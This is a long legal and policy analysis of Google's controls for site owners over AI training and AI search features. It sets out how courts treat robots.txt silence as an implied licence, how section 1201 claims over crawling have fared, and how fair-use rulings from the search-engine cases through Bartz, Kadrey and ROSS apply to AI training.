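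Google does not use the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. But excluded sites receive no visits from the AI features, and Google reports over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over a billion for AI Mode. Owners also have trouble estimating how much they would lose, because the report Google launched with the switch counted how often a site appeared in AI answers but not how often people clicked. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* that in October 2026 Google added the snippet controls and the new switch to its main help page on limiting what a site shares with Search.

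### One site under five settings

The table shows the effect of applying each setting alone to a whole site, based on Google's documentation in late 2026. "Yes" means that Google can continue the use under that setting. "Gemini" covers the Gemini app and the models Google sells through Vertex AI.

| Setting | Search display | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini training | Training of Search's own AI models | Gemini grounding |
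|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing set | Link, title and extract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google-Extended disallowed | Link, title and extract | Yes | No, for future models | **Unclear:** Google's statements conflict | No |
| nosnippet on every page | Link and title only | No | **Unclear:** probably yes | **Unclear:** probably yes | **Unclear** |
| Search Console control set to exclude | Link, title and extract | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
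| Googlebot disallowed | None, or a bare link | No | **Unclear:** other Google crawlers may still fetch pages | **Unclear:** same reason | No, once the text has left the index |

Google says nosnippet controls what Search displays and what goes directly into an AI answer. Copying a page into a training set is a different act, so nosnippet probably doesn't prevent it, but Google doesn't address this. Google also doesn't say whether nosnippet applies to the Gemini app, which retrieves text from the Search index.

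Refusing Googlebot does not stop all of Google's crawling. Google's product teams may also fetch public pages with GoogleOther, a crawler with its own token, for example for one-off research crawls. Google does not tie GoogleOther to any particular product, so an owner can't tell whether the copies it makes end up in training data. Search may also still show a bare link to a blocked page, because Google can find the address on other websites.

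A site owner who wants ordinary search results but no AI uses can get closest by refusing Google-Extended and excluding the site in Search Console. Google may still use the pages to "power Google Search as a whole", for instance to help its systems understand the language of searches and web pages. Neither setting removes anything from an existing model. Rijo reports that Google told the UK regulator it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models.

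It is unclear whether refusing Google-Extended stops Google from training Search's own AI models. On its help page for the Search Console switch, Google says that the switch does not affect training and directs owners who want to "limit training of the models used to generate responses" in Search's AI features to Google-Extended. But in its crawler documentation, Google defines Google-Extended in terms of Gemini and Vertex AI and does not mention models for Search. In 2025 a Google executive had testified that Search could train on pages whose owners had opted out.

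### The Collins testimony

The executive was Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. He testified as Google's own witness on 2 May 2025 in Washington, where Judge Mehta, who later dismissed Penske's suit, was deciding how to restore competition after ruling that Google had illegally monopolised search. Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Justice Department, asked him whether, once Google puts a Gemini model "inside the search org", the Search organisation could train on data that publishers had opted out of training. Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, which carries Bloomberg's report, reports that he answered "Correct", with the qualification "for use in search".

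Aguilar then asked how much more data Search had than DeepMind had used. Collins did not know, so Aguilar produced an internal document dated 26 August 2024 and titled "Search GenAI <> Gemini v3". It showed that Google had started with 160 billion tokens and filtered out 80 billion because they came from publishers who had opted out. These tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model processes, not the product tokens in robots.txt. Mehta asked whether publishers' opt-outs had really removed 50 per cent, and Collins confirmed that they had. The document also listed YouTube videos and records of people's search sessions as data that could improve Google's models.

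The exhibit shows that DeepMind was acting on refusals and removed a great deal of text as a result. It does not show that half of all websites had opted out, because the figures measure text, and a few large publishers with long archives could account for much of the 80 billion tokens. The 160 billion tokens are also unlikely to be everything Gemini learned from, because developers were training leading models on trillions of tokens by 2024.

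Collins confirmed that Search had the ability to train on the refused pages. In the reported exchange, he did not testify that it had trained on all 80 billion tokens or on any particular publisher's articles.

Bloomberg changed its account of the opt-out within a day. In the version that Deccan Herald carried, the opt-out covered only DeepMind's work. The updated version, Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025), describes it as covering DeepMind's work and adds that other parts of Google can train the models further for their own products. The updated account fits the courtroom exchange better, since Aguilar had asked about a Gemini model that DeepMind had already trained and handed over.

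It also suggests how the testimony and the 2026 help page could both be accurate. Suppose the news site refuses Google-Extended before Google trains its next Gemini model. DeepMind leaves the flood report out of the training data. The Search organisation then fine-tunes the finished model to write AI Overviews, and may train it on the report at this stage. Google-Extended would then "limit" the training of the model behind AI Overviews without preventing Search from training on the report. Or Google may have changed its practice since 2025, so that Search now respects the refusal too. The help page is compatible with either explanation, so a site owner can't tell from it whether refusing Google-Extended keeps an article out of Search's own models.

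### Is an AI answer part of Search?

Google leaves AI Overviews and AI Mode out of Google-Extended because it regards them as part of Search. In *AI features and your website*, Google told site owners that "AI is built into Search and integral to how Search functions", and that they therefore controlled crawling for Search through a robots.txt rule for Googlebot. In its help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google calls AI Overviews, which people cannot turn off, "a core Google Search feature, like knowledge panels".

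There is a reasonable argument for this. AI Overviews use the same index and ranking systems as ordinary results. Long before AI Overviews, Search also showed answers above its links in Featured Snippets, which are extracts from web pages. If AI Overviews are an extension of that practice, a site owner who allowed Googlebot and left extracts switched on has already accepted this kind of feature. Google also had a practical concern. In *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, written as the UK regulator opened a consultation, Google warned that new controls must not end up "breaking Search" by making it fragmented or confusing.

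Publishers reply, as Penske did, that an AI answer can replace the article instead of leading readers to it, and they say this is costing them revenue. On this view, it doesn't matter how much technology the two features share.

Google has since weakened its position that AI is integral to Search. A site can use the Search Console switch to leave the AI features and keep its ordinary listings, so the two are separable in practice. In a newer guide, Google omits the sentence about AI being integral and tells owners that a site must be "included" in Search Console to appear in AI answers. Google could still say that a feature can be both optional and part of Search, as image previews are, but it can no longer argue that Search would stop working if owners had the choice.

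Publishers also wanted a separate way to refuse fine-tuning. The Keyword reports their argument that, without one, Google could still use their content indirectly even with grounding switched off. A model fine-tuned on a newspaper's reporting might answer from what it had learned, without retrieving an article. Google's June announcement did not address this concern.

The claim that AI is integral to Search is more convincing for systems that learn from billions of pages how people spell and phrase things than for models trained to write answers. Systems of the first kind help Search find the right results, and no reader uses them in place of a newspaper, though readers might use written answers that way. Google's documentation does not clearly distinguish between the two kinds of training.

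### What owners can and cannot be taken to have accepted

The weakest premise in the argument from silence was that an owner who agrees to crawling also agrees to whatever Google does with the copy. Google-Extended makes that premise harder to defend, because Google treats crawling and Gemini training as separate choices. The exhibit from the Collins testimony shows Google applying this separation to billions of tokens.

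Google makes similar distinctions on its own site. Between 17 and 22 November 2026, it added a group to google.com's robots.txt to ask 41 named AI crawlers to stay out of Google Maps pages. Rijo (2026), in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*, found that Google had placed the group under the new shared signal against AI training. Google listed Google-Extended elsewhere in the file, with the default rules, which leave the Maps pages open to it, so Google refuses training on those pages to other companies but not to itself.

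None of this settles whether training should be allowed by default. An online shop may let customers untick a box for its mailing list. The box shows that buying and joining the list are separate, but not that everyone who left it ticked wanted the emails. Google can accept that crawling and training are separate uses and still hold that training is allowed until an owner refuses.

In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, Katie O'Donovan, a public policy director at Google, described Google-Extended as a way to opt out of "many uses of content while remaining in Google Search". Southern (2026) reports in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* that Google also cites its opt-outs alongside its fair-use defence of training.

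Google's argument from silence is strongest against a publisher that refuses GPTBot and several other AI crawlers by name but does not refuse Google-Extended. Such a publisher knows how to refuse training and has probably made a choice about Google, but that choice may not have been about training. Google-Extended also covers grounding, and *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended can appear in the Gemini app's answers and receive clicks from them. A publisher that wants those clicks but objects to training has to accept both uses or refuse both.

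What an owner's silence shows also depends on the use and the date. Before 28 September 2023, owners could refuse Gemini training only by blocking Googlebot or taking pages offline, so allowing the crawl until then reveals little about their view of the training. After that date, an informed owner's silence is some evidence of acceptance, and it became better evidence in April 2025, when Google began describing the use as training.

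Refusing Google-Extended would not have kept a site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, so it makes no difference there whether an owner left it alone. The relevant choice was whether to use nosnippet and lose the extract, and until the summer of 2026 most owners had no option that gave up less. An owner who has since seen the Search Console switch and left it on has accepted AI answers much more clearly than one who only allowed Googlebot in 2024.

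The argument that site owners consented to training is weakest for Search's own AI models. When Collins testified, Google's description of Google-Extended covered Gemini and Vertex AI and did not warn owners that Search might train on pages they had opted out. Publishers who had followed Google's instructions and refused training in robots.txt learned of this from a cross-examination.

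## Field v. Google and whether silence in robots.txt is a licence

US copyright law requires a written document only for exclusive licences and transfers. An owner can give any other permission by word or by conduct, and courts call permission inferred from conduct an implied licence. If letting Googlebot crawl a page gave Google an implied licence to train on it, Google would not need a fair use defence. The most helpful precedent for Google is Field v. Google, which it won in 2006 against a writer who could have stopped it from showing copies of his pages but chose not to.

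### What Blake Field published and what he knew

Blake Field, an author and lawyer in Nevada, wrote 51 works in three days in January 2004. He registered the copyright in each one and put them all on his own website, where anyone could read them for free. He wanted search engines to list the site, so he gave it a robots.txt file that let every crawler in. Two lines are enough for that:

```
User-agent: *
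Disallow:
```

Since no path follows "Disallow:", the rule excludes nothing.

Google's search results at the time often had a link marked "Cached", which opened the page as Googlebot had last stored it, under a notice that this was a snapshot and might be out of date. An owner could add a "no-archive" tag to a page to remove the link while keeping the page in the search results. Field knew about the tag and deliberately left it out. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Field v. Google Inc* (2006), he had decided to "manufacture a claim for copyright infringement" in the hope of making money. He asked for $2.55 million, or $50,000 per work. Google removed the cached links as soon as it learned of the complaint, before Field had formally served it.

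Field objected only to Google supplying stored copies of his pages to people who clicked a "Cached" link. He did not object to Googlebot fetching and storing the pages, so the court never had to decide whether the crawl itself needed permission.

### The five grounds on which Field lost

Judge Robert Jones ruled for Google on every ground it had raised:

- **No direct infringement.** The person who clicked the link made the copy, and Google's computers only responded automatically.
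- **Implied licence.** Field's conduct gave Google permission to show the cached pages.
- **Estoppel.** This doctrine stops people from suing over something they led the other side to do. Field knew what Google would do and intended it to rely on his silence. Google did not know that he objected, and it relied on his silence to its cost.
- **Fair use.** Showing the cached copies was a fair use even if Google was the one copying.
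- **Safe harbour.** Section 512(b) of the DMCA protects online services from damages over temporary, automatic storage. Google kept cached pages for about 14 to 20 days, which Jones counted as temporary.

Jones took his test for an implied licence from a 1927 Supreme Court patent case. The owner must have acted so that the other party "may properly infer that the owner consents to his use". Silence can be enough if the owner knows of the use and encourages it. Field knew that Google would show cached copies, knew how to prevent this, and knew that Google would interpret a missing tag as permission. He did not dispute an internet expert's testimony that this interpretation was reasonable. Jones concluded that Field had granted Google a licence "for that use".

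An AI company could build a good argument on this case. Field had a simple way to refuse, knew about it and didn't use it, and Google could not have asked the owners of billions of pages one by one. But Jones based the licence on the missing no-archive tag. He discussed Field's robots.txt file, which allowed every crawler, elsewhere in the opinion, mainly as a sign that Field wanted a wide audience. If letting a crawler in had been enough to license whatever a search engine did next, Jones would not have needed to rely on the missing tag.

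The licence was also only one of several reasons for the result, and Google would have won without it. A judge who doubts that part of the opinion can therefore disregard it and still agree that Field should have lost.

### Parker v. Yahoo

Gordon Roy Parker, who represented himself, published his books for free on his website and sued Yahoo and Microsoft because their search engines showed cached copies. He acknowledged in his complaint that both companies let owners opt out and that he had not done so. In *Parker v. Yahoo!, Inc*, Judge Mary McLaughlin (2008) found that this established an implied licence, despite the copyright notice on his site.

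She also dealt with an obvious objection to relying on the case, that Field had set a trap for Google. She wrote that his motive was irrelevant because the test is how the owner's conduct looked to the defendant. That makes the precedent more useful to Google, since it can apply to ordinary site owners too. But for the argument to work, Google must also have had good reason to think the owner knew of the use.

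Parker still kept part of his case because he alleged that both companies had continued to show his work after he sued. Courts have held that an owner can revoke an implied licence that nobody paid for, and one appeals court had held that filing a lawsuit may be enough to revoke it. McLaughlin therefore left open whether showing the copies after Parker sued infringed his copyright. Microsoft later told her that Parker had never complained or opted out before suing, and asked her to declare that it had a licence.

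Parker had earlier lost a suit against Google over excerpts in its search results. McLaughlin read that decision as allowing Google to make an initial copy of his work "for the purpose of indexing". She did not need to consider copying for any other purpose.

### Associated Press v. Meltwater

Meltwater used crawlers to collect news stories and sold its subscribers reports containing excerpts from them. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sued over articles that Meltwater had copied from the websites of AP's licensees. Meltwater replied that AP had given it a licence by not requiring those websites to block crawlers in robots.txt. An AI company would make a very similar argument about websites that don't block Googlebot.

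In *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the implied-licence argument. She applied a narrower test than Jones had. The person claiming the licence must have asked for the work, the owner must have made and delivered it, and the owner must have intended that person to copy and distribute it. Some courts do not insist on all three conditions, but they still require a "meeting of the minds", and AP and Meltwater had had almost no contact.

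Cote gave several reasons why a missing robots.txt block could not count as a licence. Meltwater's argument would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying, when the copier should have to show that it had permission. It would also give every crawler a licence, whatever the crawler did with the pages. Meltwater had no evidence that robots.txt could express "which types of use the copyright holder is permitting".

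She also saw practical problems. AP sold licences to some companies that crawled its content, so AP and each of its licensees would have to update their robots.txt files whenever AP's list of customers changed. Websites worried about copying would have to block crawlers, although most of them want search engines to visit.

Meltwater's estoppel defence failed for similar reasons. AP did not have to use robots.txt or a paywall before enforcing its copyright. Many of the licensees' websites had terms banning commercial use of their content. In at least one case, Meltwater knew of such terms and copied an AP article from the site a month later. AP had also sued one of Meltwater's competitors over scraping in 2007, so Meltwater had good reason to expect an objection.

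AP and Meltwater ended the case in July 2013 by agreeing to drop their remaining claims, according to Justia's *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc. et al*.

### Why the three cases came out differently

Field and Parker each chose not to use a control that covered the use they later complained about. The search engines honoured that control, and both men knew it. Meltwater could point only to a missing rule about crawling, and it reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions. It also did not offer to remove content at an owner's request, whereas Google had removed Field's content without being asked. Cote distinguished the two earlier cases on these grounds and did not say they were wrongly decided.

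The legal tests also differed. The licence found in Field would fail Cote's three-part test, because Google never asked the plaintiff to write anything. All three decisions come from trial courts, so another judge can follow any of them. Google would presumably prefer the approach in Field, while a publisher would prefer to sue in New York, where Cote ruled.

Cote also wrote that a crawler that makes fair use of a page does not need a licence, and that if its use is not fair, a missing robots.txt block will not create one. On that view, implied licences are largely irrelevant to crawling, including crawling by AI companies.

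### Applying the cases to AI training

Pomerantz (2025) suggests that AI companies may turn to implied licences as an alternative to fair use, and that a court might treat failure to opt out of training as permission. But the companies have not negotiated with the owners, who "may not even realize their content is being harvested". The Field test is the more favourable one for Google, so it is worth examining how far it would support Google's case.

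Suppose the imaginary news site lets Googlebot crawl it and Google trains a Gemini model on one of its articles. The table applies the reasoning in Field and Parker to three versions of the article. The first version dates from before Google-Extended became available, and the other two date from after.

| Question | Crawled and used in 2019 | Crawled in 2024, no Google-Extended rule | Crawled in 2024, Google-Extended disallowed |
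|---|---|---|---|
| Did the owner know of the use? | Probably not | Depends on the owner | Yes, at least in general |
| Was there a working way to refuse it? | Only by blocking Googlebot | Yes | Yes, and the owner used it |
| Did the owner's conduct point to permission for it? | No, only for search | Weakly, if the owner knew of the control | No |
| Has the owner withdrawn permission? | There was none to withdraw | Not unless the owner objects later | The owner refused from the start |
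| Is there an implied licence? | **No** | **Possibly**, for an informed owner | **No** |

In 2019, the news site's robots.txt file could have been identical to Field's. But the site's owner had no equivalent of the no-archive tag, and Google's privacy policy did not yet mention training a chatbot.

The answer is less obvious if Google kept the 2019 copy and trained on it in 2024. The licence in Field was for a particular use, so the relevant date should be when Google trained on the article. Google could then cite the owner's silence since September 2023. That argument might work against a publisher that was still running the site and knew about Google-Extended, but it would not work against somebody who had closed a blog in 2021 and no longer had a robots.txt file to edit.

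For an article that Google crawled in 2024, much depends on who owns the site. Google's case would be strongest against a large publisher whose staff had read about Google-Extended and decided not to use it. Even that publisher did less than Field to suggest permission, because it only stayed silent, while Field wanted the cached links to appear for his lawsuit. But McLaughlin was willing to infer encouragement from silence, so this difference might not matter to a judge who followed her.

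Google would also have trouble finding evidence as good as the expert's in Field. By 2004, search engines had been showing cached links for years, and owners of billions of pages had left them on. Publishers were suing AI companies over training by 2024, so Google could hardly argue that everyone understood a missing Google-Extended rule as permission. Google's description of Google-Extended did not mention training until 2025.

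Google's position would be weaker still if the publisher's terms of service forbade AI training. Parker's copyright notice did not help him, but a notice only marks a work as protected, while these terms would prohibit the specific use in dispute. The ban on commercial use in AP's licensees' terms counted against Meltwater. Google could reply that a crawler doesn't read terms of service and that Google had provided a machine-readable way to refuse. I expect courts to differ on this.

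It is much easier to conclude that silence is not a licence when the site belongs to a small bakery whose owner has never heard of Google-Extended. The owner does not know of the use, and Google has no good reason to think that every bakery reads its crawler documentation.

Any licence would also cover only the uses that the control governs. Silence about Google-Extended might license Gemini training and grounding, but it could not license AI Overviews, because Google-Extended does not affect them.

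The same limit creates a problem for the article whose owner did refuse Google-Extended. If Google trained Gemini on it anyway, Google would have no implied licence and would have to rely on fair use. But Google might argue that the owner refused only Gemini training and silently permitted the training of Search's own AI models. This argument is poor because the owner had no clear way to refuse that training and stay in Search, and refusing one kind of AI training gives Google little reason to infer consent to another.

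### Withdrawing permission after training

An owner who adds a Google-Extended rule in 2026 has probably withdrawn any earlier implied licence, at least for Gemini. The rule is an objection in the form Google asks for, and it reaches Google sooner than a lawsuit would.

Withdrawal was simple in Field because Google could delete the cached links, but it is harder to withdraw an article from a model already trained on it. McLaughlin's reasoning concerned what the search engines did after Parker objected, so a later refusal would bar new training but would probably not make the earlier training unlawful. It is less clear whether Google could keep running the old model. The owner's argument would be strongest if the model could still reproduce the article's text, because Google would then arguably be copying it after the objection.

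Google could argue that the licence is harder to revoke because it gave publishers search traffic in return. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its victory over Penske, in which Judge Mehta found no formal bargain between publishers and Google.

Estoppel might give Google a separate defence. The Collins exhibit showed that Google had acted on publishers' opt-outs, so Google could plausibly argue that it would have left an article out of Gemini's training data if the owner had objected. It would still have to show that the owner knew about the training and meant Google to rely on the owner's silence. The defence looks weaker for Search's own models because, according to Collins, an opt-out would not have stopped the training.

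### Is it unlawful to ignore robots.txt?

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, alleged that it used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to keep out, and that OpenAI copied its articles for training anyway. It sued for copyright infringement and also claimed that OpenAI had violated section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans breaking technical locks. Google used the same section against SerpApi.

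To win on that claim, Ziff Davis had to show that robots.txt "effectively controls access" to its articles. Under the statute, a measure does this if a visitor ordinarily needs to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to get in. A password requirement is an example. Ziff Davis also had to show that OpenAI had circumvented the control, for instance by decrypting or disabling it.

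In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can fetch a disallowed page just by ignoring the request. He also found no circumvention, because OpenAI had not disabled or broken anything.

Ziff Davis had cited Healthcare Advocates, a 2007 case in which a court treated robots.txt as a technological measure under the DMCA. Stein distinguished it because the file there prevented people from viewing old copies of a website in the Wayback Machine, an online archive whose software enforced the owner's instruction. The 2007 court had also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general.

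Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged owners to use it against GPTBot, and that OpenAI had reconfigured the crawler to bypass the files after employees found that compliance hindered their work. In a second opinion three days later, Stein (2025) held that these allegations would not save the claim even if true. Robots.txt affects a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to have it read and obey the file. This agrees with the wording of RFC 9309.

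The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was free to copy the articles. OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss the claims that it infringed copyright through training and through ChatGPT's answers, so those claims continued. A robots.txt refusal can still help a publisher with such claims, because a company that ignored an express refusal can hardly claim an implied licence and may need to win on fair use instead.

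Goldman notes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the decision also leaves open claims under other laws. A website might sue for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, such as a server) or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Goldman thinks scrapers will cite Stein's comparison in those cases too. A search of a large legal database found only 17 cases that mentioned robots.txt or robot exclusion, so judges have few other rulings to consult.

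### Later rulings on barriers to crawlers

On 31 July 2026, another judge in the same New York court reached a different result about SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated searches. In Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, he held that SearchGuard could count as an access control even though any person could see the same results. Loeb & Loeb report that he compared it to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other visitors. The decision is consistent with Stein's because a program must pass SearchGuard's test to get the page but can ignore robots.txt.

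Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is your site's robots.txt giving content to AI models for free?* had identified Reddit's approach as a possible way around the Ziff Davis ruling, since Reddit relied on more than robots.txt. AI developers have also had to defend similar claims about videos, in cases that did not depend on robots.txt. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a California judge let YouTube creators proceed with claims that ByteDance had circumvented some of YouTube's protections to train its models. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that a New York judge likewise refused to dismiss a suit against Runway AI.

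These rulings worry people who want to keep scraping legal. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) argues that copyright law should not restrict scraping when the data is not copyrightable or the scraper makes fair use of it. Stein's reading of section 1201 avoids the most extreme outcome, in which an owner could make otherwise lawful copying illegal by adding one line to a text file.

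Section 1201 offers little to a site owner dealing with Google. The Google-Extended token does not keep Googlebot out, so it is even less like a lock than an ordinary Disallow rule. The judge in Reddit's case also dismissed a claim under a separate part of section 1201 that protects against copying, because SearchGuard does not control what people do with content once they have it. Google-Extended does not physically control that either.

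Google's public promise to honour the Google-Extended token may matter more. Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleging among other things that it had publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit. According to Mondaq, the court found that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claim under California's law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A site owner who could show that Google had trained Gemini on pages that blocked the token might therefore have a claim for the broken promise as well as for copyright infringement.

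## Search display and AI training under US fair use

If training an AI model is fair use, Google can train on a web page without the owner's permission, so it hardly matters whether an owner who allowed Googlebot also agreed to training. Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", but the company that copied the work must prove that its use was fair. Search engines have proved this repeatedly since 2003, and AI companies now rely on those rulings. However, the courts gave weight to features of search that training mostly lacks and that AI answers share only in part.

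### The four factors

Judges weigh four things:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work, since factual writing gets less protection than fiction
3. how much of the work the defendant copied
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value

The first and fourth fair use factors usually decide the case. Under the first, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. Under the fourth, they ask whether the use substitutes for the original, such as when people read the copy instead of buying the book.

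In Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court told judges to examine the specific use in dispute, because the same copying may be "fair when used for one purpose but not another". So a ruling that Google may copy the imaginary news site's flood report for its search index would not settle whether Google may train Gemini on the report.

### How search engines won

In Kelly v. Arriba Soft (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that an image search engine's thumbnails were fair use. Arriba Soft had copied 35 of Leslie Kelly's online photographs of the American West, shrunk them to thumbnails and deleted the full-size copies. Kelly had made the photographs as art, while the thumbnails helped people find images and were too coarse to replace the originals. Arriba had to copy each picture whole so that searchers could recognise it. The judges expected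 the thumbnails to send people to Kelly's site.

Perfect 10 had a better argument about its market because it sold small versions of its photographs of nude models for mobile phones, as well as subscriptions to its website. Other websites had reposted its pictures illegally, and Google's image search showed thumbnails of them. In Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007), the Ninth Circuit still held that the thumbnails were fair use. Google had turned each image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and nobody had shown that people were downloading thumbnails to their phones instead of paying Perfect 10.

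Authors Guild v. Google (2015) extended fair use for search the furthest. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, mostly without asking the copyright owners, to build a search engine for their text. A search showed up to three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently withheld parts of every book and showed no snippets from works such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where one snippet might be all the reader wanted. After weeks of trying, the plaintiffs' researchers could recover no more than 16% of a book. The Second Circuit ruled for Google, although Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use".

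Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. His example was a student who needs to know what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the book. He gave this loss little weight because copyright protects an author's expression but not historical facts.

### Two services that showed too much

Meltwater, the news-monitoring company that AP sued, also argued that it was a search engine and that its excerpts were fair use. Judge Cote rejected this too. Meltwater's subscribers clicked through to fewer than one in a thousand of the AP stories they saw excerpts from, so the excerpts were replacing the stories. She didn't think using a crawler and an algorithm was enough to make a business a search engine in the relevant sense.

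TVEyes recorded television around the clock and let its clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News challenged only the clips, not the search function. In 2018 the Second Circuit found the clips somewhat transformative but not fair use, because they gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programmes while Fox received nothing. A service that lawfully helps people search a work can therefore still infringe copyright by delivering too much of it.

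### What carries over to AI

The table compares Google's uses of a news article on the features that helped search engines win.

| Feature | Ordinary search result | Training | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends people to the source | Yes | No | Partly, through links in or beside the answer |
| Shows little of the work | Yes, a title and short extract | Yes, unless the model reproduces memorised text | It varies, and the answer may convey most of the article's facts |
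| Rarely replaces the work | Usually | Depends on what the model goes on to write | Disputed |
| Has a different purpose from the work | Yes, finding things | Arguably, learning patterns in language | Doubtful for news, since the answer and the article both inform the reader |

The fair use argument for training is weakest on the first row. A trained model's parameters contain no link to the flood report, so the pointer argument from Perfect 10 doesn't help Google. Google Books is a better precedent for training, because the court allowed Google to copy whole books internally for a purpose that involved showing readers very little of the text. The court also approved of the research that the scans made possible, such as counting how often a word appears in different decades.

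One objection is that the scans produced information about books, whereas a language model produces more writing. Nobody would read a graph of word frequencies instead of a novel, but people might read a generated story or news summary instead of one by a human, a kind of substitution Leval did not have to consider.

AI answers are closer to search because they often link to their sources. The Roosevelt example may also help them. Penske's complaint, for instance, discusses its article on the MTV Video Music Awards. The winners' names are facts, so a plain list of them would probably not infringe copyright, even if nobody then opened the article. An answer that followed the article's wording, structure and choice of detail would be riskier. In November 2025 a New York judge let news publishers proceed with a claim that summaries by Cohere, another AI company, copied their style and expression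 closely enough to infringe, but did not decide whether the summaries infringed.

Grounding also requires making an internal copy before the model generates an answer. A court would probably judge that copy by its purpose, as in Google Books, so its fairness would depend largely on whether the answer is more like a snippet or a TVEyes clip.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training language models. Both cases were about books.

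In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over the training of Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown the paper copies away. Judge William Alsup considered these acts separately. He found training "exceedingly transformative", comparing the model to a reader who learns from books to write something different. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one.

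Alsup's fair use ruling did not cover the pirated books Anthropic kept in a permanent central library, including books it might never use for training. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) stresses this distinction in its headline. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* quotes Alsup as writing that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies". Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those books.

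In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over Llama, a model that Meta had also trained on books from pirate sites. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, and Meta's expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

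The two judges disagreed about competition from the model's output. The plaintiffs in Bartz had warned that AI would produce a huge number of rival books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competing writers, and said copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because schoolchildren will each write a few things in a lifetime, while a company can use one model to generate endless books at almost no cost. He thought these books could reduce sales of the originals even if none copied them, a harm he called market dilution. The plaintiffs in his case had offered almost no evidence of it.

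Chhabria suggested that dilution would vary with the kind of work, and that a model able to write accurately about current events might badly damage the market for news. A famous novelist's readers are less likely to switch to AI-generated books. News publishers may therefore have a better case than the novelists who lost, if they can prove lost sales or subscriptions.

Neither decision binds other courts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both depended on the evidence before the judge, which makes it risky to cite either for a general rule that training is fair use.

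### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a court opinion. A contractor used thousands of these headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). Each memo paired a question with four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". ROSS's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

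ROSS's finished product showed users passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain, and never the headnotes. ROSS could therefore argue, as AI companies generally do, that it had copied only to train. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected that argument. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court saw training as an intermediate step in building a product with much the same purpose as Westlaw, and found the use "minimally transformative at best". ROSS had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

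The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it "would not create any new expression". Judge Stephanos Bibas had drawn the same distinction in the trial court in 2025, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today" (Jenner & Block, *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*). AI companies can therefore still argue that a model that writes new text is more transformative than a search tool that retrieves existing text. But the distinction may also hurt them, because such a model can compete with the works it learned from in ways that ROSS's system could not.

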